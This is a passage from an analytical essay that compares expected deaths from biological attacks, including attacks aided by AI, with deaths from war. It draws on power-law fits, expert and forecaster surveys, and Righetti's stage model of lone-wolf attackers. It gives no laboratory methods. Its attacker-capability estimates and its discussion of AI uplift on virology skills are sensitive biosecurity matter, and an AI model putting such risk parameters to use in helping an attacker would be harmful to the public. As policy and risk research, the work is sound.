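| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 71,000 | About 1 in 4 × 10²⁶ |

No terrorist has come close to killing a million people in a biological attack, so there is no evidence from attacks of that size to show which of the two curves is right. The probabilities they give for 5 billion deaths differ by a factor of more than 10²¹. Any probability of extinction estimated from such data therefore depends mostly on which curve the researcher chooses.

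The choice of curve affects expected deaths much less, changing them by a factor of about ten. Expected deaths per attack equal the area under the curve of P(deaths > x). For the plain power law, stopped at 8 billion deaths, that area is about 2 × √8,000,000,000, or 179,000 deaths. With the cutoff, it is about 17,700. At one attack a year, these are also the expected annual deaths. If only one attack in 42 kills anyone, they fall to about 4,300 and 420 a year.

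### Grilo's fits to pandemics and conflicts

Grilo used his corrected data to rank the 524 years from 1500 to 2023 by the share of the world population killed by epidemics. He fitted a Pareto distribution to the two worst years, then to the three worst, and so on until he had included every year. For each fit, he calculated the chance that epidemics would kill everyone in a year. There is some reason to fit only the severe years, because years in which epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity account for 94% of the average death toll.

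The results moved up and down as he narrowed the selection:

| Mildest year included (share of humanity killed) | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.202% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1.31% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 7.30% | 1 in 1 million |
| 7.39% | 1 in 93,000 |
| 10.1% | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The last row uses only 1519 and 1520. Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over the years it lasted, so the two years have nearly the same toll, 10.1% and 10.3% of humanity. A line through two almost equal values drops almost vertically, which produces the tiny probability. Four of the next-worst years, 1545 to 1548, also reflect much the same epidemics in the Americas. The extreme end of the data therefore contains far fewer independent disasters than years.

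Grilo thinks the most severe years should carry the most weight, but accepts that two years are too few to support a conclusion. He thinks the historical record alone does not rule out extinction by pandemic, but his own guess for the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion a year, far lower than all but one of the fits in the table.

Joshua, a commenter who had analysed the same epidemics differently, questioned the use of the Pareto distribution. He found that a power law with a cutoff fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events. Without a cutoff, he said, the curve implied more pandemics on the scale of 1918 or COVID-19 than the record contains. Grilo replied that he thought the Pareto distribution was worth examining, but not necessarily right. Joshua also pointed out that the worst pandemics last for several years, so a yearly toll understates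 them. Grilo defended the yearly measure, saying that only a yearly toll of 100% of the population is equivalent to extinction, because births can replace losses spread over a long period.

Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, and Pareto distributions to the worst years. He concluded that the yearly chance of extinction was astronomically low. But the 111 types gave very different estimates, with a 5th percentile of zero and a 95th percentile of 5% a year. The high figure is not credible, because humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries at a 5% risk every year. It is harder to tell whether the zero is right.

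In Grilo's earlier analysis of wars since 1816, a generalised Pareto distribution explained 99.8% of the variation in the tail and gave an extinction risk of exactly zero. An ordinary Pareto distribution explained 99.7% and gave a risk of 0.0122% a year, or about 1 in 8,200. The fits are too close to settle which distribution is right. Grilo prefers the generalised form because the frequency of very large events usually falls faster than a power law implies. He cites as a precedent David Roodman's work on solar storms, in which the same change of distribution lowered the estimated risk of an extreme storm about a hundredfold.

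A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, the post with that analysis, thought something had gone wrong, because Grilo's preferred estimate was equivalent to one extinction every 15 trillion years in a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. About a third of the data came from before 1900, when a war across several continents on the scale of the Second World War was not possible, so a distribution fitted to the data may not describe the risk of war today.

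Uncertainty about the model also raises the estimate. Suppose someone assigns 99% probability to the curve that gives zero and 1% to the one that gives 0.0122%. The combined risk is 0.01 × 0.000122, or about 1.2 in a million a year. To defend a figure as low as one in trillions, a forecaster has to be almost certain that every model that gives a higher risk is wrong. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly argue that when the probability of a biological weapons catastrophe appears very low, doubts about the estimate usually raise it. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, attributes the field's deep uncertainty to the fact that any cause of extinction would be either historically very improbable or unprecedented.

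### Casualty totals from scenarios

Long before anyone fitted these curves, governments and international bodies compared weapons by estimating the effects of a single hypothetical attack. *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (World Health Organization, 1970) considered a biological attack on a city of 500,000 people and estimated from about 150 to 95,000 deaths, depending on the agent. The agents that killed few people could still make tens of thousands ill, so ranking agents by deaths gave a different order from ranking them by casualties.

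In *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1993), an advisory body to Congress, estimated that a biological attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb between 570,000 and 1.9 million. Both ranges cover densities of 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre, which accounts for a roughly threefold difference between the low and high estimates. The rest of the biological range comes from conditions on the day of the attack.

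People often cite this comparison as evidence that biological weapons can rival nuclear ones. That is a fair reading of the totals, but they estimate deaths from an attack that works as planned. Neither publication adjusts its totals for the chance that no one attempts such an attack or that it fails, and neither counts deaths in other countries if an epidemic spreads. The figures cannot be compared with yearly war deaths without an estimate of how likely a successful attack is.

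Death tolls from tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts act out their response to an imaginary crisis, are even weaker evidence. In Clade X, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in 2018, an engineered virus killed 150 million people in 20 months. In the center's 2019 exercise, Event 201, a new coronavirus of natural origin killed 65 million in 18 months. The designers determined these tolls by choosing how contagious and deadly each disease was and whether a vaccine would arrive in time.

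After COVID-19 appeared, the Center said that Event 201 had not been a prediction. Such exercises test how leaders share information, close borders or allocate scarce vaccines under pressure, so a scenario has to be severe enough to make those choices difficult. Averaging the death tolls from several exercises would show only how severe their designers tend to make them.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

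The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that published estimates of biological extinction risk are too high and poorly supported. He mainly criticises Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over about a century. An existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Spread evenly over 100 years, Ord's figure is about 340 in a million a year, more than 200 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law estimate for terrorism. Thorstad argued earlier in the series that even Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates have little credible support.

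Thorstad bases part of his case on resilience. Bubonic plague killed 25% to 50% of the people in affected regions without ending civilisation there. Scientists have confirmed only one case of disease driving a mammal species extinct, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord accepts both points, and uses the fossil record to argue that natural pandemics are very unlikely to cause extinction. Thorstad objects that Ord offers almost no argument for his 1-in-10,000 figure for natural pandemics, and not nearly enough for his much higher figure for engineered ones.

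Thorstad also disputes what past weapons programmes show. Ord presents the Soviet programme, which employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, as a warning. But Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord describes Aum Shinrikyo as a group that sought to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad says that research on the cult contradicts them. If he is right, Aum Shinrikyo is no longer one of the few known examples of a group with both that motive and some scientific skill.

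In the forum discussion of *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Steven Byrnes objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would not produce an existential catastrophe. Byrnes wrote that the relevant question is what 10,000 different natural pandemics would do, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. He also thought it was a mistake to demand that studies of amateur biology today provide empirical evidence about amateur biology in 2085. Grilo agreed that technology would change the risk but noted that vaccines and protective equipment would also improve, and he still found Ord's figure quite high.

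Other replies concerned Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical. ClimateDoc, a pseudonymous commenter, traced the claim to a four-person panel and two papers with seven authors in total. Another commenter, JWS, pointed out that Thorstad had cited generalists' low forecasts from a forecasting tournament but omitted the specialists' higher ones. These objections weaken his appeal to authority but do not affect his argument that Ord has not shown how a catastrophe would come about.

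Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and advised a European government on biological matters, supported Thorstad. He argued that the harm from an amateur attack would remain regional, because only a large and sophisticated operation could cause wider harm. Kaufman answered that Laas had overlooked contagion. Contagion does make an attacker's resources a poor guide to the eventual death toll, but Kaufman assumes that the attacker already has a suitable pathogen, which Thorstad wants his opponents to prove.

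In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad separately argues that calculations of the value of preventing extinction often ignore other dangers that humanity would still face, among other errors. This matters for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost-effectiveness claims, which assume that a saved humanity would keep a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years. It does not affect expected annual deaths, which count only people alive at the time.

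The reply most relevant to a comparison with war came in the discussion of a different post, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*. A commenter observed that Thorstad writes mostly about extinction, and that AI could make it easier to start a pandemic that kills very large numbers of people even if the risk of extinction remains tiny. Thorstad cites Gryphon's assessment because the largest toll it considers, 80 million, is far short of extinction. That would still be more people than died in the Second World War.

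## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Curves fitted to past attacks cannot show what AI might change, because AI played no part in those attacks. Researchers have therefore asked specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate probabilities. Their answers are informed opinions, and in some surveys the same people also answered questions about war.

### The 2025 study of AI and human-caused epidemics

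The survey most directly about AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (LLM means large language model), published in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

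Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI systems had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, that ability was measured by the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virology experiments. In another, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a live virus.

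| Scenario | Median expert's chance for 2028 | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise a live virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column is each probability multiplied by 100,000, the smallest death toll that counts. The true expected death toll would be higher, but the institute did not ask how many people such an epidemic would kill on average. If the average were a million, AI that matched the virologists would raise expected deaths from 3,000 to 15,000 a year. The higher figure is about 6% of UCDP's count of war deaths for 2025.

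Under the safeguards in the last row, developers keep the parameters of the most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaks (attempts to get round their restrictions), and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from AI.

The gap between 0.4% and 0.3% understates the risk AI would still add, because screening would also lower the 0.3% baseline. The forecasts are also conditional on the measures being in force. They don't include the probability that governments will pass the laws or that every leading developer will comply.

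### A capability that arrived early

Most respondents expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

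Taken literally, this means that the experts' forecast for 2028 is now 1.5%, since the condition has come true. But respondents who expected the test result in the 2030s, and had to imagine it in early 2026, may have pictured AI that had advanced much faster than expected in every respect, and so was good at planning and guiding laboratory work as well as answering questions. If the test was just easier for AI than respondents thought, o3's score is weaker evidence of danger than the result they imagined.

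A later survey by the institute gives some support to this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports answers from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute planned this survey after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, whatever the death toll.

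The low figure has other possible explanations. The two surveys had different panels, and respondents to the second may have assumed that developers had added safeguards, or may have known the earlier 0.3% estimate and stayed close to it. Still, anyone who uses 1.5% as the current expert estimate has to explain why a panel surveyed after the test result gave a figure one-fifth as high.

Both surveys cover "human-caused" outbreaks, which in the second survey include accidental laboratory leaks. Anyone who answered 0.3% and thinks leaks are possible must therefore put the probability of a deliberate attack lower than that. The institute did not ask respondents to divide their figure between attacks and leaks.

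### How far apart the answers were

Responses varied widely around the medians. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, these probabilities would correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

The average answer could be much higher than the median. Those quartiles imply an average of at least about 0.33%, and if the highest quarter of respondents gave 5% on average, the panel's average would be at least 1.3%. Neither the average nor the median is automatically the right figure. A few careless or extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it also gives no extra weight to a minority who think the danger is large and may be correct.

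Parry and colleagues could check some of the forecasts because the survey accompanied a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 16% and 8%, although the groups were small and the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

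Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Respondents to the two surveys erred in opposite directions. Those in the first expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, while those in the second expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. An estimate of 1.5% based on the test score depends on the link between answering questions and doing laboratory work, which the trial suggests was weak for the models of mid-2025, though later models may do better.

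Respondents also estimated the chance of an outbreak given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. The fivefold advantage in the first case would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than those three skills. The median respondent expected the success rate with AI to be just 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those two forecasts deserve little confidence, because the earlier panel badly misjudged the speed of AI progress on the virology test.

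### Surveys that also asked about war

Two older surveys allow a direct comparison with war, although neither concerned AI-enabled attacks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll taken at the Oxford conference. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 2% chance of extinction from this poll, which also included questions about smaller disasters and about war.

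The other survey is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years.

| Group | Event before 2100 | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear weapons | All wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
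| Oxford participants | At least 1 million dead | 30% | 30% | 98% |
| Oxford participants | At least 1 billion dead | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Oxford participants | Extinction | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.8% | 4% | – |
| Specialists | Catastrophe | 3% | 8% | – |

In the last row, biorisk experts gave the pathogen figure and nuclear experts gave the nuclear figure. The superforecasters answered both questions, so their row is the better comparison. They judged a nuclear catastrophe to be five times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen.

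Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a 30% chance of a pandemic with at least a million deaths by 2100, equivalent to about 0.4% a year. This is slightly higher than the 0.3% baseline that the institute's 2025 panel gave for 2028, even though the panel's threshold was only 100,000 deaths and the Oxford participants made no assumption about chatbots.

Minimum expected deaths follow from the thresholds. For the tournament, each probability multiplied by 800 million and spread over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 gives:

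| Group | Engineered pathogen, deaths per year | Nuclear weapons, deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 82,000 | 410,000 |
| Specialists | 310,000 | 820,000 |

These figures leave out attacks and wars that kill less than a tenth of humanity. Even so, three of the four are higher than UCDP's count of about 245,000 war deaths in 2025. By the superforecasters' estimates, engineered pathogens have a lower expected death toll than current wars, and nuclear catastrophe, though rare, has a higher expected toll than either.

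For the Oxford poll, the same method gives much larger figures of about 2.6 million expected deaths a year from the largest engineered pandemic and about 6.3 million from all wars. These figures assume a population of 8 billion and count each band of probability at its lowest death toll. Most of each total comes from the possibility of human extinction. The comparison slightly overstates war's relative toll, because participants estimated the combined deaths from all wars but only the deaths from the single biggest pandemic. The figures are also rough because they combine medians for different thresholds.

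The groups disagree far more about engineered pathogens, where their estimates range from 0.8% to 10%, than about nuclear disasters on roughly the same scale, where they range from 4% to 10%. A comparison between biological risk and war therefore depends mainly on which group's biological estimate one uses.

The tournament's teams gave some of the reasons in their notes on questions about the use of biological weapons. Bridget Williams, who summarised the notes with the institute, reports that many forecasters doubted anyone would choose such weapons, because states and terrorists have other ways to kill people that are cheaper and easier to aim. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological deterrent, that a few groups might want to kill indiscriminately, and that technology could remove some of the practical drawbacks. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard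 it is to engineer a virus that is both lethal and contagious enough.

For nuclear weapons, the main disputes were about how to count Cold War close calls and whether smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter" that ruined harvests. Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, and nuclear experts put it at 0.55%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the two groups differed less over the chance of catastrophe, and suggests that they disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

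The specialists' ranking of the two dangers also changes for extinction. The biorisk experts gave a 1.01% chance of extinction from pathogens of all kinds by 2100, almost twice the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters gave 0.012% for pathogens, about a sixth of their nuclear figure. Williams, however, writes that every group in the tournament rated biological risk below nuclear and AI risk, for both extinction and catastrophe.

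The tournament's biological estimates are weaker evidence than its nuclear ones. To avoid spreading dangerous ideas, the organisers asked about catastrophic pathogens only in private surveys before and after the main event. Participants therefore could not discuss their answers to these questions, although they could for nuclear war. Only 14 people counted as biorisk experts, more than half of them graduate students, and seven completed the final survey, so one or two different answers could have changed their median substantially.

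### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A much larger survey appears to give a far higher risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, reports a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, experts judged 24 risks from AI over the following five years.

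The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from "weapons and cyberattacks" was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). The interval shows only the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts' estimates may have varied much more. The average fell to 12% on the assumption that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

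Neither figure can be converted into an estimate of deaths from biological threats. The category covers malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and experts gave one answer for all of them. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial loss, or did comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

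MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, lists ten areas of harm, of which only physical harm directly concerns death and injury. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever area was easiest to picture or measure, such as financial loss. The pilot's $10 billion threshold for financial loss proved too low because annual damage from some of the risks already exceeded it, so the team raised it to $100 billion.

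Press coverage nevertheless presented the result as a forecast of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by giving a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The full definition appears later in the article, but a reader who stops at the first sentence will take 21% as the chance of millions of deaths.

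The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show why reading the 21% as a forecast of a million deaths from biological weapons would be misleading. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. On that reading, it would be 15 times the institute's baseline, for an event with at least ten times as many deaths. Some of the gap arises because Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians. Adding the 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" would be even more misleading, because the two categories overlap and an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both.

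The study was designed to rank risks from AI and identify who should deal with them, and it is useful for those purposes. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for severity, and 26.8% of the experts named them among their three greatest concerns, a larger share than for any other risk.

### How much weight the answers can bear

People who study catastrophes may be unusually worried about them. Williams and colleagues recruited some of the tournament's experts through organisations working on existential risk and through the Effective Altruism Forum, and expected them to be more concerned than a typical group at a health security conference. Saeri and colleagues say the same of experts who nominate themselves. They invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey.

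The way respondents were selected is a good reason to distrust the highest figures, especially those from the Oxford conference. Selection is less of a problem for the 2025 study, because its experts included laboratory biologists, and its superforecasters, who were invited for their record in predicting geopolitical events, gave similar answers. Righetti also found that five superforecasters and six experts who reviewed his model had medians similar to his own, but they had just read his estimate, so their answers were not independent of it.

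Superforecasters have no clear advantage on questions of this kind. Their record comes mostly from forecasting events a few months or years ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of the 38 tournament questions with known answers, they were about as accurate overall as the specialists. They did worse on four measures of AI progress, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so accuracy on those questions does not show which group to believe about pandemics.

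People are bad at estimating very small probabilities. In a public survey alongside the tournament, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2030, and the same chance by 2050, although the second period is more than three times as long. Superforecasters gave 0.001% for 2030. Many members of the public probably used 1% to mean "very unlikely".

Williams found that biorisk experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar probabilities for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons, but very different probabilities for catastrophe as a whole. The experts may have had other routes in mind. If not, at least one group's overall estimate was inconsistent with its estimates for the individual routes.

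Forecasters can reduce such errors by working from frequencies, but here the record is nearly empty. Most of the tournament's forecasters counted no past attack with 100,000 deaths. A common statistical shortcut, the rule of three, gives an upper limit when something has never happened:

**Highest plausible yearly chance ≈ 3 ÷ (number of years without an event)**

For the 125 years from 1901 to 2025, that limit is 2.4% a year, with 95% confidence. Every median in the institute's two surveys is below it, as are the quartile answers of 0.005% and 1%. The record therefore can't be used to determine which of these estimates is most accurate, and it is even weaker evidence about a future in which more people have the necessary skills.

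Waiting to see whether a large outbreak occurs will not help much either. The probability of ten years without one is 97% if the true chance is 0.3% a year, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 190 years without a large outbreak to favour the lower figure over the higher one by ten to one.

On the tournament's resolved questions, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which supports combining answers. However, the median did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Agreement is also not evidence of accuracy when people can see one another's answers. The range of estimates narrowed sharply in Parry and colleagues' second round, but by then respondents had learned the result of the trial and what the others thought.

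Forecasts about intermediate steps are easier to check than the probability of an epidemic. The virology test and the laboratory trial each showed within months that respondents had been wrong, and in which direction. Researchers could also check forecasts of how many people try to obtain a pathogen, how often screening stops an order and how many novices complete a task. If forecasters give only an overall probability, readers can't see these separate judgements.

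## Models that break an attack into stages

A stage model makes these separate judgements visible by multiplying the number of possible attackers by the share who could make a weapon, the share who would try, and so on down to the number of deaths. Anyone who doubts the total can find the figure they disagree with and change it. Righetti's report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, applies this method to epidemics started by lone wolves. He chose its values after reading case studies, interviewing specialists and looking at the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel.

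### Six parameters and three groups of people

The model is one multiplication:

**Expected annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D**

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to make an attempt.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police.
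- R is the share who would put at least a month's work into causing an epidemic in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti sets A, L, O and R separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and people with neither. He does this once for the baseline and once for a hypothetical AI system that has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make a moderately complex virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with the system than without it. In the second, the system helps graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in a 2023 study.

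| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would not be stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

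The arrows mark values that change in the AI scenario.

The numbers of people are the firmest figures in the table. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplies these by the number of graduating classes still of working age, discounting older classes because they were smaller and learned techniques that have since changed. He keeps the roughly 60% who could afford an attempt, then multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 20 million STEM graduates and 100,000 PhDs. He raised the PhD figure to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

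The share of people who could make a virus depends partly on how long they keep trying. Righetti assumes that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Combining these rates with forecasters' estimates of success, he calculates that 85% of the STEM graduates who succeeded would have persisted for at least six months.

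In his example, eight people would work for one month and two would work for three. A month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. Expected successes are 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI let everyone make three attempts in a month, expected successes would rise to 10 × 0.5 = 5. Helping only the two persistent people would have a much smaller effect, so a large effect requires AI to help those who would otherwise give up.

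Righetti gets the 20% chance of an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus is suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one, and an 80% chance that the outbreak then takes hold. The product is 16%, which he rounds up. He bases these guesses on private conversations with specialists and publishes few details for security reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was little help because its members split into two camps over whether a suitable virus is known.

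The simulation gives these results, with 90% credible intervals in brackets:

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| AI also helps find new viruses | 1.3% (0.17–15%) | About 50,000 (3,000–984,000) |

In the last scenario, Righetti raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The number of capable people stays the same, so nearly all the extra deaths come from deadlier epidemics.

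### The multiplication by hand

Multiplying A, L and O gives the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying that by R gives the expected number of attacks per year.

| Group | Capable people, baseline | Attacks per year, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Attacks per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,100 | 0.0060 | 40,200 | 0.0121 |
| STEM graduates | 66,000 | 0.0020 | 726,000 | 0.0436 |
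| Others | 66,000 | 0.0007 | 660,000 | 0.0132 |
| Total | 152,100 | 0.0087 | 1,426,200 | 0.0688 |

Multiplying the baseline rate of 0.0087 attacks a year by a 20% chance of an epidemic per attack and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives roughly 4,300 deaths a year. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 34,000. Both totals are more than twice the published figures of 2,000 and 14,000.

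Righetti's summary table contains a labelling error, but it does not explain the discrepancy. The table describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that PhDs fail twice as often as everyone else. His text says that PhDs would do better, and a more detailed table gives nearly the same figures as success rates. Reading O as the share stopped gives the AI scenario 2.8 million capable people and a 2.4% yearly chance of an epidemic. Reading it as the share not stopped gives 1.4 million and 1.4%, much closer to the 981,000 and 1.05% that he reports.

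The gap in deaths arises because the published totals are medians. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every parameter from its range, and reported the middle result. The range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of deaths follows a bell curve, the median is the square root of 100,000 × 10,000,000, or 1 million, and the mean is about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the table. Replacing 2.5 million with 1 million in the hand calculation gives about 1,700 and 14,000 deaths a year, almost exactly what he published.

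Expected annual deaths are a mean, however, so the published figures are too low for that purpose. For a lognormal spread, the mean follows from the median and the 90% interval:

**Mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit) ÷ 3.29**

At the baseline, σ is ln(35,000 ÷ 146) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.67, which makes the mean about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. The same formula gives a mean of about 58,000 for the AI scenario. That mean is 24% of UCDP's count of war deaths for 2025, while the scenario's published median is 6%.

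The higher figures depend on the probabilities assigned to the largest epidemics, and nobody can check those probabilities. Righetti warned his reviewers that a lognormal curve can give too much weight to enormous epidemics. In his example, ruling out any death toll above 10 million lowers the mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. The mean is still the right starting point for a single expected value, but the weight given to the largest epidemics is open to debate.

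The choice matters less for some decisions. Either figure is high enough to support Righetti's conclusion that the AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. He also converts the 12,000 added deaths into about $100 billion a year, at $8.75 million per life. The same conversion using means gives more than $400 billion.

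### Where the added deaths come from

PhDs account for 70% of expected attacks at the baseline. In the AI scenario, they account for less than a fifth and STEM graduates for almost two-thirds, because there are over a hundred times as many graduates. Making Righetti's changes one at a time shows how much each contributes to the hand-calculated total:

| Change, added to those above it | Deaths per year |
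|---|---|
| Baseline | 4,300 |
| STEM graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 14,200 |
| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 17,300 |
| Others' success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 20,200 |
| STEM graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 34,400 |

The trial that defines the scenario would measure only the change in the second row, which adds about a third of the extra deaths. The rest come from assumptions about the effects on PhDs, other people and would-be attackers' motives. Nearly half come from the assumption that people are more willing to try when success looks more likely. That doubling has such a large effect only because it is applied after the other changes, and at the baseline it would add just 1,300 deaths a year.

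Righetti's simulations show the same interaction. Raising only STEM graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, leaves the total below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their willingness, to one in a million, leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000.

Better planning, the other ability that defines the scenario, does not change O. Righetti reasons that planning help would raise everyone's chance of avoiding failure outside the laboratory, but that the people AI newly makes capable would be less gifted on average than those who could already succeed. He assumes these effects roughly cancel out. The assumption is plausible, but it means that the size of the improvement in the planning test has no separate effect on the total.

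### Which figures carry the uncertainty

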